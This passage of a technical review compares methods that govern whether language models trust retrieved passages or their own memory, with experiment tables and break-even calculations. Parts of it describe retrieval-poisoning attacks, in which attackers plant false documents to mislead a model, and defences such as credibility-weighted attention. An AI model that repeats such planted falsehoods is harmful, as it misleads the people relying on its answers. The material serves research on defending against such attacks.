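Prompting has a clearer advantage on CounterFact. In the same six models, it raised the share of answers that followed the false sentence to 97%, while PH3 raised it to 85%. It also lowered the score on irrelevant sentences by only 10 points, while PH3 lowered it by 34. The default prompt for this dataset contained no instructions or examples, and Hagström and colleagues suspect that this inflated the gains of every method. They ask whether some methods help only when the original prompt is poor. PH3's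 results on Natural Questions, where the default prompt had both instructions and examples, fit that suspicion.

Fine-tuning gave the most uneven results. Hagström and colleagues trained the models on examples that mostly had relevant passages, though many had an irrelevant passage or none, and taught them to give their own answer when the passage was irrelevant. On Natural Questions, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gained 5 points on true passages and 16 on distractors. The instruction-tuned version gained 17 points on distractors but lost 17 on true passages. Training a model to ignore irrelevant passages seems to make it sometimes ignore useful ones too.

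On a third dataset, DRUID, whether the edits help depends on how success is measured. DRUID pairs claims from fact-checking sites with evidence from the web, and the model answers "True", "False" or "None". In 84% of the items labelled as conflicting, the evidence is insufficient to settle the claim, so BCU rewards the answer "None". PH3's context setting raised Qwen2.5-7B's BCU score on conflicting items from 23.6% to 50.1%, but its accuracy against the fact-checkers' verdicts on the same items fell from 57.6% to 30.5%. Both results reflect much the same change in behaviour, which would suit an operator who wants the system to admit that the evidence is inadequate, but not one who wants the right verdict.

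Hagström and colleagues looked for the combinations of model and method with the best trade-offs between following relevant passages and ignoring irrelevant ones. A combination qualified if no other did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. No PH3 setting qualified on any dataset. On Natural Questions, the qualifying combinations ranged from a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model (74.2% on relevant passages and 46.3% on irrelevant ones) to a 7-billion-parameter model that first judged whether the passage was relevant (59.1% and 73.3%).

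This comparison is somewhat unfair to PH3, because it pools models of different sizes and nobody ran PH3 on the 32-billion-parameter ones. But even within each of the four Qwen models, the unedited version did at least as well as the context setting on both measures.

### Steering vectors and distractors

The best evidence on how distractors affect an edit that works comes from steering vectors. These change the hidden state directly, not the attention heads, so the results may not carry over to PH3 or JuICE. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five steering methods on four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

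They built the vectors from 256 NQ-Swap examples and used another 100 to choose the strength and position of the edit. Like ContextFocus, the simplest method, difference in means, builds the vector by averaging and subtracting, but it uses wanted and unwanted responses. A wanted response gives the planted answer when the passage supports it, and an unwanted response gives the original answer to the same prompt. To preserve the model's ability to answer from memory, the wanted examples also included questions with no passage, paired with their original answers.

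They then ran each model on 500 test questions under three conditions:

- With a passage containing a planted answer, all five methods made all four models more faithful, by 8 to 27 percentage points.
- Without a passage, accuracy changed by between −7 and +5 points, and most of the changes were close to zero.
- With a distractor, accuracy fell in every case, by 10 to 25 points.

One question asks who won the American college basketball championship in 1994. The right answer is the Arkansas Razorbacks. The distractor says, correctly, that the Kentucky Wildcats won in 1996. Goyal and Daumé wrote the distractors by hand and scored only whether the model gave the original answer, so their results don't show how many of the new mistakes were copied from the distractors.

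Researchers are most likely to check the middle condition, as Li and colleagues did for JuICE's memory setting. In Goyal and Daumé's experiment, steering would have looked nearly harmless on that check. The damage appeared only when the model was given a passage it should have ignored.

The training examples may explain this. As Goyal and Daumé describe them, the model either saw a passage and had to follow it, or saw no passage and had to rely on memory. A vector could satisfy both conditions by making the model copy from any passage it is given. No example required the model to ignore a passage. By contrast, the fine-tuning in CUB included irrelevant passages and mostly made models better at ignoring them.

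In some cases, editing nearly eliminated correct answers. When given a distractor passage, unedited Qwen2.5-7B was right 25% of the time, and difference-in-means steering cut this to 4%. The distractor had already hurt the model, which was right 42% of the time with no passage.

### How many good passages an edit needs

Whether such an edit is worth using depends on how often the retriever finds a good passage. Let $q$ be the share of questions for which the passage contains the right answer, and suppose that every other question gets a distractor. If the edit raises accuracy by $G$ with good passages and lowers it by $L$ with distractors, overall accuracy changes by

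$$qG - (1-q)L$$

This is positive when

$$q > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B with the difference-in-means vector, the gain is 0.17 and the loss is 0.21. The break-even share is therefore 0.21/(0.17 + 0.21), or about 55%. Below that, the edit does more harm than good. The same calculation for the other three models gives:

| Model | Change in following planted passages | Change in accuracy with distractors | Break-even share of good passages |
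|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +17 points | −21 points | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +25 points | −21 points | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +10 points | −18 points | 64% |
| Gemma-2-2B | +14 points | −13 points | 48% |

The figure ranges from 44% to 64% across all five methods. By comparison, Kwiatkowski and colleagues report that annotators marked a long answer for only 49% of Natural Questions examples, although the Wikipedia pages were among the top search results.

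These break-even shares are probably too low. The calculation assumes that following a planted passage more often translates directly into more correct answers when the passage is true. But the planted answer almost always differs from what the model would otherwise say, whereas a true passage often agrees with it. When they agree, the edit has little to correct. If $c$ is the share of good passages that contradict the model's own answer, and the edit helps only with those, the condition becomes

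$$q > \frac{L}{cG+L}$$

Without a passage, Llama-3.1-8B answered 49% of the questions correctly, so a true passage could correct it on at most 51%. With $c = 0.51$, the break-even share rises from 55% to 71%. Huang and colleagues found that the passage contradicted their model's answer in only 16% of the Natural Questions items where the model had a stable answer and the passage clearly agreed or disagreed with it. With $c = 0.16$, the break-even share is 89%. The 89% may be too pessimistic, because the 16% leaves out questions on which the model had no stable answer and the edit might have helped.

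The other assumptions could shift the result either way. They are that the model sees one passage at a time, that no passage is false, that real distractors are as misleading as the handwritten ones, and that all mistakes are equally bad, though a medical service might prefer a model that fails to use a good passage to one that confidently repeats an irrelevant one. If some passages are false, each one on a question the model could have answered adds to the losses, so the retriever has to do even better.

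For PH3, the simple formula gives 50% on CounterFact, because the context setting gained 35 points in following false sentences and lost 35 points of accuracy with unrelated ones. That figure is far too favorable, since the models already knew nearly all the facts and a true sentence could correct almost nothing. On Natural Questions, PH3 produced no average gain to weigh against the losses. Only Pythia-6.9B clearly improved, gaining 3.2 points on true passages and losing no accuracy on distractors.

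### True and false passages together

Search systems usually return several passages, but both CUB and the experiment by Goyal and Daumé give the model one at a time. Hagström and colleagues explain that the influence of each passage is hard to separate when there are several, and that many of the methods they tested were not built for more than one. Jin and colleagues used five passages in their original test of PH3, but did not check the effect of a false one.

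A simple calculation suggests what to expect. Suppose that each passage adds 2 to the score of the answer it supports and that memory adds 1 to the score of "Paris". With one passage for Paris and one for Rome, Paris leads by 3 to 2, which gives it a probability of 73% if these are the only two options. Now consider two edits:

| Passages | No edit | Copying doubled | Memory removed |
|---|---|---|---|
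| One for Paris, one for Rome | 73% | 73% | 50% |
| One for Paris, two for Rome | 27% | 5% | 12% |

When the passages are evenly split, stronger copying raises both answers equally, so neither gains an advantage, while removing memory takes away the only thing that favoured the true answer. When false passages outnumber true ones, both edits make the model more likely to give the false answer. With two passages for Paris, the true answer, and one for Rome, Paris starts at 95%. Doubling copying raises that to 99%, but removing memory lowers it to 88%.

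Real models do more than add up the support for each answer. When Yu, Xing and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B evidence for both the memorised answer and the planted one, it chose the memorised one far more often. Memory therefore seems to be a strong tie-breaker, at least when the memorised answer also appears in the text. An edit that weakens memory could remove some of this protection against planted answers, although in a similar test by Jin and colleagues, GPT-2 XL copied the memorised answer from the text.

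A false passage can also affect how the model represents the true ones. Tokens attend to earlier text, so the hidden states of a true passage contain some information from any false passage before it. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) examined this in prompts where an attacker had planted some of the documents. Hidden states from the genuine documents were significantly less likely to produce the right answer under ordinary attention than when each document could attend only to itself.

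This is a problem for any edit that strengthens copying. Even if a head attends to the right passage, the vectors it copies from may already carry traces of the wrong one. Separating the documents reduced the attacks' success, but the model sometimes gave a different wrong answer, taken from a benign document or its own memory. As with the memorisation ratio, a fall in one kind of error doesn't guarantee more correct answers.

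## Edits that depend on how far the passage can be trusted

A method that follows good passages and resists bad ones needs information about which passages to trust. Researchers have taken this information from credibility scores, the model's confidence, labels in the training data, and an estimate of how often the retrieved text is right.

### Scaling attention by credibility

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses credibility scores that come from outside the model. Each retrieved document has a score, and the method makes selected attention heads attend less to documents with low scores. In the paper's example, a document that correctly names Wilhelm Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics has a score of 0.8, and one that names Albert Einstein has a score of 0.1.

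They choose the heads by a form of causal tracing, which changes one component at a time and measures the effect on an answer's probability:

1. Give the model a question with several documents, one of them false, and record the probability $P_0$ of the false document's answer.
2. In one head only, set the attention on the false document to zero, and record the new probability $P_1$.
3. Score the head by $P_0 - P_1$, averaged over 100 questions. Rank the heads, and use another 100 questions to decide how many to edit.

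For a new question, each chosen head multiplies its attention to document $i$ by

$$\bar s_i = \frac{s_i - \min(s)}{\max(s)-\min(s)}$$

where $s_i$ is the document's score, and then rescales its attention weights so that they sum to one. The question itself keeps a factor of 1. In the example, the factors are 1 for the Röntgen document and 0 for the Einstein one, so the chosen heads ignore the false document completely. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 would give the same factors, which means that a good document can lose all its attention in these heads just for having the lowest score. The main experiments always include at least one false document, so they don't measure this cost.

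The *CrAM* (2024) preprint tested CrAM on 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Each question came with four Wikipedia documents and one news-style text that GPT-3.5 had written to support a wrong answer. The "ideal" scores were 10 for every Wikipedia document and 1 for the false text, while the estimated scores came from GPT-3.5's rating of each document. The table shows exact-match accuracy.

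| Method | NQ: Qwen1.5-7B | NQ: Llama2-13B | NQ: Llama3-8B | TriviaQA: Qwen1.5-7B | TriviaQA: Llama2-13B | TriviaQA: Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, no false text | 27.6 | 28.9 | 33.1 | 55.3 | 62.5 | 64.3 |
| No edit | 10.5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 36.8 |
| CrAM, ideal scores | 29.1 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 52.9 | 59.9 | 64.4 |
| CrAM, estimated scores | 23.1 | 25.1 | 30.7 | 52.1 | 56.2 | 62.2 |
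| Dropping low-scored documents, estimated scores | 21.6 | 23.7 | 26.6 | 49.5 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Scores in the prompt, estimated | 12.5 | 11.2 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 20.5 | 49.5 |

A single false text more than halved accuracy on Natural Questions, and CrAM with ideal scores undid the loss. But ideal scores would also make it possible to delete the false text, and the first row of the table shows the accuracy after deletion. CrAM beats deletion by 1.5 to 4.7 points on Natural Questions, but on TriviaQA it is over two points worse for two models and level for the third. Deng and colleagues suggest that CrAM can do better because the false texts often deny the right answer by name, as in "not Röntgen, but Einstein", which gives the model a hint. That advantage would disappear if the false text never mentioned the right answer.

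With estimated scores, CrAM beats dropping documents by 1.4 to 4.5 points. The margins for the two weaker models could be due to chance, but those for Llama3-8B, which exceed four points, are probably real. On Natural Questions, replacing ideal scores with estimated ones lowers performance by 6 to 8.5 points, so the quality of the scores matters more than the choice between editing attention and deleting documents. The scores may also have been unusually easy to estimate, since the false texts were written like news and the true ones came from Wikipedia, whose style an attacker could imitate.

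Editing all 1,024 heads of Llama3-8B, instead of a chosen subset, lowered accuracy with ideal scores from 36.9% to 22.4% on Natural Questions. CrAM is good evidence that an attention edit can make a model follow some documents and resist others in the same prompt, provided that something else has already identified which ones to trust.

### Detecting a conflict and siding with the passage

The model's own activations might be able to supply the score. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) presents ProbeRAG, which checks these activations for signs of conflict. GPT-4o first splits the retrieved text into single statements, and the system keeps those most similar to the question. The unmodified model then reads each statement, and a probe (a small classifier) predicts from the hidden state whether the statement contradicts what the model has learned. The researchers trained the probe on pairs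 from a knowledge-editing dataset, each containing an original fact and a conflicting edited version.

The probe generalised fairly well. For Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 97% on the dataset it came from, 88% on ConFiQA and 82% on SQuAD with conflicts added. ProbeRAG marks the conflicting statements in the prompt and fine-tunes the model with the loss

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}(1-\alpha_{ij})$$

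where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, and $P$ contains the pairs in which $j$ belongs to a conflicting statement. The second term rewards the model for attending to statements that contradict it. Values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.3 worked best. Higher values increased the attention further but made the answers worse.

On ConFiQA's single-fact questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave the passage's answer 91.7% of the time, up from 49.0%. The model still reached 86.4% without the probe, so most of that gain came from the rest of the method, including fine-tuning on other ConFiQA items. The probe made more difference on FaithEval, where it raised the score from 47.6% to 64.4%.

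The probe detects whether a passage contradicts the model's memory, not whether the passage is wrong. ProbeRAG therefore directs attention both to a false statement that Rome is the capital of France and to a true statement that corrects an outdated fact. Someone could reverse the sign of the attention term and use the same probe to build a model that always answers from its memory. The main tests count the passage's answer as correct, so they can't measure the harm of following a passage that is wrong.

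### Choosing a source while decoding

Intent-Guided Decoding (IGD), the method in *When Context Misleads*, can side with either source. It leaves the model's components alone and only changes how the model picks each token. For every token, the model computes probabilities from the user's full prompt ($p_{\text{user}}$), from a prompt that tells it to follow a short extract of the retrieved text ($p_{\text{ctx}}$), and from three prompts without any retrieved text, whose average is $p_{\text{mem}}$. IGD combines them as

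$$p_{\text{final}}(v) \propto p_{\text{user}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{p_{\text{mem}}(v)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

A positive $\lambda$ moves the answer towards the passage and a negative one towards memory. When the two sources nearly agree, $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise, its direction depends on a trust value

$$T = \sigma\big(\operatorname{logit}(d) + \log r_{\text{ctx}} - \log r_{\text{mem}}\big)$$

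where $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability. Each $r$ measures confidence: it is 1 if a source puts all its probability on one token and 0 if it spreads it evenly over the top 16. The number $d$ depends on the user's instruction, and is 0.9 if the user wants the model to follow the text strictly and 0.3 if the user warns that the text may mislead. IGD favours the passage when $T$ is above one half. With $d = 0.3$, the passage must therefore be more than 2.3 times as confident as memory to win. With $d = 0.9$, memory wins only if it is more than nine times as confident.

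IGD pushes towards memory more strongly when the three answers without a passage agree. It returns the answer from memory directly if those three answers are stable, memory favours the memorised answer over the passage's by a factor of at least three, and the full prompt doesn't favour the passage's answer.

The researchers tested five models on three question sets with true passages and three with misleading ones. The table shows their average accuracy, judged against the true answers. Both the modified and unmodified models got a prompt that warned about misleading text.

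| Model | True passages, unmodified | True passages, IGD | Misleading passages, unmodified | Misleading passages, IGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7 | 82.3 | 17.3 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.2 | 81.4 | 30.0 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 83.7 | 79.7 | 35.6 | 58.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.9 | 69.1 | 13.4 | 42.6 |
| Phi-4 | 81.3 | 77.3 | 32.5 | 56.9 |

On average, IGD gained 34 points with misleading passages and lost fewer than four with true ones. When the prompt asked the models to follow the text strictly, IGD instead made them give NQ-Swap's planted answers 3 to 18 points more often. JuICE, by contrast, requires someone to choose one of two directions and find separate heads for each.

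The choice of questions probably favors IGD. NQ-Swap and one of the true-passage sets both derive from Natural Questions, but without a passage, Qwen3-32B answered 70% of the NQ-Swap questions correctly and 35% of those in the true-passage set. The model could therefore answer from memory more often when the passage was misleading than when it was true. A method that relies on the model's memory when the model seems confident will score very well on such a mixture. The experiment doesn't separately report the harder case, in which the model is confident in a wrong answer and the passage gives the right one.

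Still, the model's confidence seems informative. Replacing the three memory prompts with one in Qwen2.5-14B lowered accuracy with misleading passages from 73.7% to 54.5%, though it raised accuracy with true passages from 81.4% to 85.5%.

### Learning how far to use memory

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, do edit components. They multiply the output of each feed-forward layer by a number that depends on the current hidden state $h$:

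$$\alpha_\ell = 2\,\sigma(w_\ell\cdot h + b_\ell)$$

The factor can range from 0, which removes the layer's output, to 2, which doubles it. It starts at 1, so the model is initially unchanged. Training adjusts only $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, using reinforcement learning that rewards answers for matching a reference and for having the right format.

The information about whether to trust a passage comes from the reference answers. The researchers asked the model each question five times without a passage and kept the questions on which at least three answers agreed. If the agreed answer was wrong, they paired the question with a passage containing the right answer and rewarded the model for giving the passage's answer. If the agreed answer was right, they paired the question with a related passage that did not contain that answer and rewarded the model for keeping its own. For Qwen3-8B, this produced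 14,265 training examples, about half of each kind.

The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores on new questions built in the same way. Each score is the word overlap with the right answer (F1), averaged over six question sets.

| Memory | Passage | Unmodified | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Contains the right answer | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| Right | Lacks the right answer | 40.5 | 52.0 |
| Wrong | Contains the right answer | 66.1 | 66.1 |

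SPARK improved the model's resistance to bad passages by 11.5 points without making it worse at using good ones. This is the most encouraging result for an edit of internal components, especially because the steering vectors Goyal and Daumé tested all reduced accuracy with distractors. SPARK also barely changed the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (from 74.8% to 74.7%).

However, Li, Huang and colleagues call the passages in the middle row "wrong" when many are only distractors. In one example, the question is about Joe Ford's football club, and the passage describes Peter Ford, who played for different clubs. The edit could learn to recognise whether a passage answers the question without learning anything about whether it is true. The results on ConFiQA, where the passages do contain a planted false answer, fit this explanation. SPARK made Qwen3-8B give the false answer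 slightly more often on single facts (from 27.2% to 28.6%) and clearly more often on chains with one false link (from 21.3% to 30.3%).

The gains on ordinary test sets also have more than one cause. Qwen3-1.7B gained 9.2 points on three of these sets, but a version trained only to use the right format gained 5.3. The larger Qwen3-8B gained less than one point on average across all six sets.

### The case against fixed rules

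Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that many of these methods can't work well everywhere, however carefully someone tunes them. To test this, they built GRACE, a benchmark that keeps the question fixed and changes only the context. The context is a list of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and each question appears with four versions of it:

- The original facts, which lead to the right answer.
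- The same facts with a necessary one missing.
- The same facts with the necessary ones replaced by false copies.
- The original facts and the false copies together.

The model's knowledge is the same in all four versions, so any difference in its answers comes from the context. This avoids the problem with IGD's question sets. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero.

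If a share $\pi$ of contexts is right and the rest are wrong, a method that takes no account of $\pi$ has the score

$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S_{\text{right}} + (1-\pi)\,S_{\text{wrong}}$$

which is a straight line between its results on right and wrong contexts. Someone who knew $\pi$ could always pick the best method for that share, and so would never do worse than any single line. The table shows both ends of the line for Llama-3.1-8B on 675 questions. AdaCAD is a version of context-aware decoding that boosts the context more when it changes the model's predictions more, and Astute RAG starts from the model's own knowledge.

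| Method | Right context | Wrong context |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.7 | −19.1 |
| Context-aware decoding | 60.3 | −45.5 |
| AdaCAD | 66.8 | −61.5 |
| Astute RAG | 21.5 | −8.9 |

AdaCAD has the best score with right contexts, but it beats the plain prompt only if more than about 79% of contexts are right. It adapts to each question by setting its weight to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the context. This divergence measures how far two distributions differ and is the same if they are swapped, so when the context contradicts the model's memory, the weight can be the same whichever of the two is right.

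The measurements support this. When the context was wrong, the average weight at the first token was 0.345 if the model knew the answer and 0.343 if its own answer was wrong. For a larger Qwen model, both figures were 0.169. Llama could answer 267 of the questions without a context. When given a wrong context for these questions, it answered incorrectly 20% of the time with the plain prompt, 48% with context-aware decoding and 70% with AdaCAD. With the plain prompt, it mostly declined to answer.

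### Does the argument hold?

The objection to AdaCAD is convincing, but the evidence for the general claim about divergence has gaps. The measure is symmetric, but its value could still depend on which source is right, for example if wrong memories were usually vaguer than right ones. The comparison of 0.345 with 0.343 covers only wrong contexts, whereas choosing a source requires comparing conflicts in which only the context is right with conflicts in which only memory is right. Averaged over the whole answer, the weight was also slightly lower when the model knew the answer (0.154 against 0.171), and AdaCAD's score no longer fell as the weight rose.

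The straight-line argument is correct, but a fixed method can still do well at both ends of the line if it has good evidence about which source is right. With perfect evidence, the share of right contexts would no longer matter. SPARK raised one end without lowering the other, at least for distractors.

The strongest reply to Pham and Tran is that the missing evidence may come from the confidence of each source taken separately, or from outside the model. Bayes' rule shows how it would help. In a conflict,

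$$\frac{P(\text{context right}\mid E)}{P(\text{memory right}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{context right})}{P(\text{memory right})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{context right})}{P(E\mid\text{memory right})}$$

where $E$ is the evidence. Suppose the context is right in 70% of conflicts and memory in 20%, so the odds favour the context by 3.5 to 1. Knowing only that the sources disagree leaves those odds unchanged. Now suppose that the model gives the same answer in six attempts out of six, and that this happens in 90% of conflicts when memory is right but only 15% when the context is. The second ratio is then 1 to 6, and the odds shift to about 1.7 to 1 in favour of memory.

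Pham and Tran accept that their result about symmetric measures doesn't apply to entropy, which IGD uses to measure confidence. IGD uses the divergence only to decide when to intervene. IGD's formula for $T$ also combines a prior with a comparison of the two sources, much as Bayes' rule does, but the prior comes from the user's instruction rather than from a measured share of correct passages.

Their own system relies on confidence as well. The model writes down what it knows about the question in six separate attempts, and a small network estimates how likely each note is to be true, partly from how many attempts produced it. The model then reads the context with these notes, and a classifier gives each candidate answer a probability $P$. If the operator expects a share $\pi$ of contexts to be right, the system adjusts the answers that come from the context:

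$$\operatorname{logit} P' = \operatorname{logit} P + \operatorname{logit}\pi - \operatorname{logit}\pi_0$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the share of contexts in the training data that are right, 25%. The method gives the most probable answer if that answer's probability is above one half and otherwise declines to answer. A context answer with a probability of 40% would rise to 86% if the operator expected 75% of contexts to be right, and fall to 18% if the operator expected 10%.

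With Llama and $\pi$ set to 25%, the system scored 57.6 on right contexts and −4.1 on wrong ones, better than the plain prompt on both. When the researchers presented every note as certain, the score on wrong contexts fell to −32.7. So the model's confidence, unlike the size of the disagreement, helps show which source is wrong.

The model's confidence is a poor guide when the model is consistently wrong. On 1,000 questions about housing law, the Qwen model's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, and the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the plain prompt. The system's confidence estimates also transferred poorly to ordinary text. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contain altered facts, the Llama version gave its answers an average probability of 49%, but only 18% were right. It still beat the plain prompt by 11 points, but a method that ignored the documents did better than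 both.

The operator also has to estimate $\pi$, probably by checking a sample of retrieved passages by hand. On GRACE, the researchers supplied the true value of $\pi$ when they compared methods across different mixtures. A single share can't distinguish a careful source from a careless one in the same collection, but a credibility score for each document, as in CrAM, could. Operators could also use such a score to set the direction Minder and colleagues found, which switches a model between relying on its memory and relying on the passage. Nobody has tested that combination, and none of the thirteen methods Pham and Tran compared on GRACE edits attention heads.
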